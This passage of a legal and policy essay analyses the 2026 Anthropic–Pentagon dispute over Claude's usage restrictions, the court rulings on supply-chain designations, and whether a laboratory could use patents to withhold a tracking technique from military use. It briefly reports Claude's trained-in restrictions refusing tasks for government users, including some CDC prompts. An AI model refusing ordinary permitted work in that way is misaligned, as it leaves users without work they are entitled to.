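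- **Supply the existing model on the existing terms.** This is closest to the Act's ordinary use, in which a factory fills a military order first.
- **Supply the existing model without the two bans.** The rules under the Act let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government could have replied that a limit on military operations has little to do with price or payment.
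- **Train a new model without built-in restrictions.** Anthropic could have objected that it did not sell such a product, and that the government was forcing it to create one. It might also have argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers its choices about how a model answers.

The second demand would have given the department most of what it wanted, because the disputed limits on Claude Gov were in the contract.

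### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
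| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can review these decisions |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must stop dealing with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under section 4713.

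### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The department had justified the measures with a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" it. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes and that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

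Lin did not believe the government feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. His officials kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that the designation did not satisfy section 3252.

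The judge did not give Anthropic any control over military operations. The department remained free to choose another supplier, and her March order had expressly not required it to use Claude. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for its public criticism, but a customer can still lawfully stop buying from a company that won't accept its terms.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, objected that the judge had given too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. This argument is serious because commanders need to know in advance that the software will do what their plans require, and because voters can remove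 the officials who make military decisions but not a company's executives. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

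Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. He relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. In one 2025 incident described in the California record, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

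Katsas also cited a dispute over an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in it, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record linked the episode to Palantir and the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

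The main legal question was whether openly stated restrictions can count as manipulation. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, not on its reasons.

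Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". An army can keep an old copy of a model indefinitely, but the copy loses value as adversaries adopt better ones. The power to withhold or redesign the next version therefore gives a developer real control, even over a customer that runs the current version on its own network.

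The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, in reasoning reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had awarded it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. She noted that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without trouble, and that nobody suggested it was a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

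Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute and did not reach the constitutional claims. She argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

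The text of section 4713 gives some support to both sides. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the majority's reading covers much ordinary business. Many software companies limit how customers may use their products, and some build those limits into the product. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to press suppliers to accept the government's terms.

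The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The government can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain under the other statute even if it loses under section 3252.

### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's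 statements about the threats it had in mind point to a narrower law.

The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force unless the court changes the result.

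### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. One of them, xAI, had already agreed to let the military use its Grok model for all lawful purposes on classified systems. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

OpenAI's contract also permitted "all lawful purposes", but the company said it had kept protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It would run its models from the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. It soon added contract wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater".

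OpenAI's approach relies more on access than Anthropic's did, since a company that hosts the model can see and block more. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to OpenAI too. If its safety software refused a lawful military request, the department could call this a denial of function, whatever OpenAI's motives.

The government has also considered making such terms standard outside the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, published a draft clause that would require an AI supplier to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also bar the supplier's system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would bind a supplier only if the agency adopted it and included it in that supplier's contract.

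Meta can end a Llama licence after a breach, but the word "irrevocable" would stop a supplier from doing the same. An irrevocable licence still might not oblige the supplier to build the next model. A company could finish its contract and decline to sign another, although it would then lose the business of federal agencies that buy on those terms.

### The same refusal with only a patent

Suppose the laboratory receives the same ultimatum as Anthropic but has no tracker to supply, only a patent on the tracking method, which any competent contractor can implement. Like Anthropic, the laboratory answers that it cannot in good conscience agree.

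| Part of the refusal | Company that controls the model | Laboratory with only a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to sign | The army must do without new versions of that model | The army can use the method anyway and owe compensation |
| Withholding code, weights and staff | The army must find another supplier | A contractor builds its own tracker |
| Training in restrictions | They come with each copy the company delivers | The contractor leaves them out |
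| Banning a use by contract | The ban binds the army if it signs | The army has signed nothing |
| Criticising the use in public | Protected speech | Protected speech |

The laboratory keeps its right to speak and to refuse help, but under section 1498 it cannot stop the army from getting the tracker. Hegseth would not need to threaten the laboratory with the Defense Production Act. He could ask a drone maker to build the tracker, put the usual consent clause in the contract and leave the laboratory to sue for a royalty.

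A supply chain designation would also have little effect on a laboratory that supplies nothing. It might matter if the laboratory sold other products, because it could keep them out of military systems, but the Pentagon would not need it to obtain the method.

The patent does have two advantages over control of a model. The laboratory can claim compensation if the army uses the method without permission, whereas Anthropic has no claim if the army switches to a rival's model. The laboratory can also sue a private security firm that builds its own tracker with the method, and perhaps obtain an injunction, while Anthropic can't use its control over Claude to stop anyone from using Grok.

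A laboratory could patent the method and offer its own tracker only as a hosted service. If it then refused to serve the army, the army would have to do without the laboratory's trained model and the help of its engineers. This would matter more if the tracker were hard to rebuild from the published patent.

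## Cost, delay and the case for withholding a technique

A laboratory that can't keep its tracking method out of the US Army's drones might still have reasons to enforce its patent. The patent could make the drones more expensive, make a supplier wary of signing a contract, give the laboratory something to bargain with, or draw attention to what the Army is building. Whether enforcement is worthwhile depends on how strong these effects are and whether withholding the method is wise at all.

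### What a patent can do without stopping a use

Raising the cost of using a technique is a poor way to stop a state. A royalty would be a small part of the price of a drone programme and might not come out of the Army's budget. The laboratory, meanwhile, could spend several million dollars taking its claim to trial. A small surveillance company is more vulnerable to these costs because it has to pay its own lawyers and usually can't pass its liability to the government.

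Patents made contractors hesitate to build equipment for the US Navy in 1918, but Congress protected them within months. Some companies go ahead even without such protection. *The CRISPR Revolution*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes firms racing to develop products with the gene-editing tool although it was unclear how, or whether, they would get a licence. A cautious supplier may also switch tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made American AI riskier for American defence contractors relative to Chinese models with openly published weights. A contractor that feared the laboratory's patent could likewise build the same drone with a free tracker.

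Officials have taken the bargaining power of patents seriously. During the Second World War, there were worries that Manhattan Project scientists would use patents to control how others used their inventions, according to a radio story carried by WVIA (2008). By the end of the war, the government owned patents on nearly everything in atomic research. *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes an attempt to secure a patent monopoly over the whole field. Today the government seldom needs to own the patents, because it holds a licence to many inventions it funded and can use the rest under section 1498.

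Anthropic was in a stronger position than a patent owner because in early 2026 Claude was the only AI model on several of the Pentagon's classified systems. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that this gave the company some leverage but also exposed it to pressure. A laboratory with only a patent would have to offer something the Army can't take, such as its engineers' help, in return for limits on the drone.

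According to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Leo Szilard hoped that a secret military patent on the chain reaction would make British officials examine the idea and pay for research. He never expected the patent to stop Germany, and the officials did not fund the research. Wellerstein thinks the patent achieved little beyond keeping Szilard interested in the problem.

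A patent application can attract publicity. In December 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on mixing human embryo cells with those of a monkey, ape or other animal to produce a part-human creature. He had devised the method with the activist Jeremy Rifkin. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) reported that Newman had never made such a creature and never intended to. He wanted to stop anyone from using the method and to force the courts to reconsider patents on living things. On 1 April 1998 the head of the patent office, Bruce Lehman, announced that the office would never approve the patent. *Gods and Monsters* (Dowie, 2004) reports that no commissioner had done this in the office's 200-year history.

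According to Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005), the patent office rejected the application in February 2005 because the creature would be too close to human, and Newman had hoped for that result. But the rejection left him with no patent to enforce. In 2021 scientists in China and the United States reported growing embryos that contained both human and monkey cells.

The laboratory could seek attention in the same way, by applying for a patent on a method of following demonstrators and sending the application to newspapers. A lawsuit can also put allegations on the public record, as Geospatial's did.

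### Patenting a technique in order to refuse licences

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that people who fear a technology should invent it first, patent it and sue anyone who uses it. The author admitted to knowing almost nothing about patent law and had found no inventor who had done this, although Newman had tried it. One example is FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers, the kind of model behind most chatbots. The author argued that if an activist had patented it, AI would have been less profitable and fewer researchers would have worked on dangerous capabilities. The author also suggested that inventors could sell such patents cheaply to a nonprofit that would enforce them.

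The author raised several objections to the plan. Patents are national, and secretive AI companies could probably infringe them without anyone noticing. Patents also last only 20 years, so an inventor more than 20 years ahead of everyone else would bring the technology forward by patenting it.

One commenter thought the owner would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies changed their behaviour. Another compared the plan to gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it. The author replied that somebody will probably invent a profitable technology anyway, whereas gain-of-function research would lose its appeal if its grants stopped.

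The most damaging objection came from a commenter, who warned that activist lawsuits could push AI companies to patent, and so publish, methods they now keep secret. Large technology companies often defend themselves by collecting patents and trading licences with other patent owners. A reply, apparently from the author, accepted the objection as a reason to abandon the plan for AI. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can't use its patents to threaten an activist who makes nothing. But under section 273 of the patent statute, a company that was using an invention commercially at least a year before someone else applied for a patent generally has a defence, even if it kept the invention secret.

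Another commenter suggested that the activist patent many ideas without doing the research, to avoid advancing the technology. American law does not require an applicant to build an invention, but the patent is invalid unless it describes the invention in enough detail for others to make and use it. Readers could then learn the dangerous method from the patent.

The post also raised the possibility that a research exemption would leave academics free to use a patented method. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) mostly removes this problem in the United States, because it left the exemption very narrow. The physicist John Madey moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989, and two patents he owned covered some of its equipment. Duke removed him as director in 1997, he resigned the next year, and the university kept using the equipment. A trial judge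 excused Duke because it was a non-profit body doing research.

The appeals judges rejected that reasoning. They held that even research with no commercial application furthers a university's legitimate business, which includes teaching students and attracting grants. They also relied on an earlier case in which the government could not claim the exemption for testing patented rotor systems on helicopters. An army that tests the tracking method would therefore owe compensation for the tests.

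Britain and Germany have broader exemptions for experiments on the patented invention itself. An engineer in Munich could test how the tracker works without a licence, but could not necessarily use it as a tool in an unrelated study.

Under the narrow American rule, outside researchers who check the handover method for flaws could be infringing the patent. The laboratory could promise not to sue them, but it would need to publicise that promise. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* notes that academics fear litigation even when they may not need a licence.

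### The argument for withholding

The argument for withholding a technique depends on four premises:

1. The technique makes a harmful use more effective.
2. The user has no good substitute.
3. Withholding the technique does not make the weapon or surveillance system more dangerous.
4. A private owner may properly make the decision.

The tracking method makes harmful uses more effective. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Pentagon's Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%. A tracker that learned from ten pictures and adapted to changing light could help reduce these errors, but it could also help an army strike more often. The United States reportedly selected over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against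 Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven.

The handover method slows a weapon down by making it wait for an officer, but it could also persuade commanders to use a system they would otherwise distrust. It might also help the system meet a proposed legal requirement. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in 2026 would require the military to send uncertain AI outputs for additional human review.

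Armies can probably find substitutes for both methods. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unrestricted AI from someone else. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

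Withholding the tracker would therefore mostly delay its use. If a rival needed two years to match it, the delay would be at most two years, which would matter if legislators used that time to set limits. A tracker that nobody could match would be worth withholding for longer, but the state would also have more reason to override the patent. The handover method is easier to replace with an older one, though the replacement might be worse at detecting its own errors.

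Whether withholding the tracker makes a weapon more dangerous depends on what the army would do without it. If the army would attack anyway with a poorer tracker, it might hit the wrong lorry. If it would not attack, withholding the tracker protects the people in the lorry and anyone nearby. In mass surveillance, accuracy causes much of the harm. A poor tracker may lead police to arrest an innocent person, but an excellent one lets them follow everyone at a protest. The laboratory therefore has a better case for keeping the tracker from mass surveillance than from weapons.

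The case for withholding the handover method is much weaker, because an army without it may field a less reliable weapon. Suppose a targeting system examines 1,000 objects and misjudges 50. With the method, it refers 100 doubtful cases to an officer, including 40 of the 50 mistakes. The officer corrects 30 of them and makes no new ones:

> 50 − 30 = 20 mistakes left per 1,000 objects

Withholding the method would then leave 30 more mistakes. But the method helps only if the officer has the time and confidence to disagree with the machine. If the officer approves whatever the machine suggests, all 50 mistakes remain. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) cites a decade of research suggesting that people exercise less moral agency when AI has authority over what they know. According to Just Security, operators of Israel's Lavender targeting system reportedly often treated its recommendations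 like human decisions.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many objects the army examines. If the method led the army to examine 5,000 objects instead of 1,000, the same error rate would produce 100 mistakes, twice as many as the original system made.

Withholding the handover method is therefore useful only if it would prevent or sharply limit use of the weapon. That is unlikely with an army that already relies on AI for targeting, especially one that can use the method without permission. The laboratory would probably do more good by publishing the method, along with evidence about how long officers need to review a case properly.

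### Who may decide

Rozenshtein argues that in a democracy the military must control how it uses its tools. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then choose the jet's missions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called the company's position "undemocratic". He said the Pentagon would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

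However, Congress has passed few such rules. Rozenshtein notes that it has required some reporting on military AI but has not decided which uses to allow. When a company yields to the Pentagon, executive officials often make that decision instead of legislators. He wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military may buy and what suppliers must, or must not, build into them. Unlike a company's terms, a law would still apply after the Pentagon changed suppliers.

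The democratic objection also has less force against a patent owner than against a company that controls a model. Congress created patent rights but, in section 1498, reserved the government's power to use inventions without a licence. The Army can therefore still use a laboratory's invention if the laboratory refuses to license it. The objection is stronger when the laboratory asks a judge to stop city police from using a tracker that elected councillors approved. Even in *Continental Paper Bag*, which protected owners who leave their inventions unused, the U.S. Supreme Court set apart cases involving the public interest.

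The case for letting inventors decline to take part is also strong. Rozenshtein accepts that companies may choose their customers and should not have to do work they find objectionable. He considers this compatible with democratic control because the company can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another supplier.

But a patent also lets the laboratory sue an engineer who worked out the same tracker alone. It would then be controlling a stranger's work, and its own conscience is a weaker reason for that than for declining to help. The laboratory could reply that it would share responsibility for any weapon built with its invention. That is a fair answer to a contractor who learned the method from the patent, but not to an engineer who never saw it.

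According to *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, private owners act quickly, understand the technology and can change their terms when new risks appear. But they answer to few people besides shareholders, may abandon their commitment under commercial pressure, and can use the same power for bad ends. Myriad Genetics used patents on two genes linked to cancer to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests, until the Supreme Court invalidated key claims in 2013. A law that lets the laboratory refuse arms makers would also let another owner refuse a civil rights group.

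In *Use the patent system to regulate gene editing*, Parthasarathy (2018) would give this power to governments. She proposes an advisory committee of officials, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others, which would seek citizens' views and sort inventions into categories. Some would receive no patent. For others, the government would monitor licensing and could force the owner to license broadly if the price was too high. Her model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which separated inventions that nobody could patent from those that the government or private owners could. She argues that public control would be more transparent and legitimate than private licences. She also sees an advantage in patent offices seeing inventions early, which Wernick considers a weakness.

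*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* calls the proposal a "half-way house". People who disagree about a technology would also disagree about who should sit on the committee, so the committee might be slower than a private owner and less legitimate than a legislature. Parthasarathy herself acknowledges that some developers would create harmful technology without a patent, and she sees patent law as only one of several kinds of regulation.

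Her plan has a further problem with weapons, because the government that runs the committee also buys the drones. Congress meant the atomic patent rules to keep bombs out of private hands. A similar system for AI could give the government ownership of the tracking patent and keep the method from private security firms, but the Army would still have it. The plan suits the handover method better, because if the laboratory refused to license it or charged too much, the government could make it available to every hospital and army contractor that needed it.
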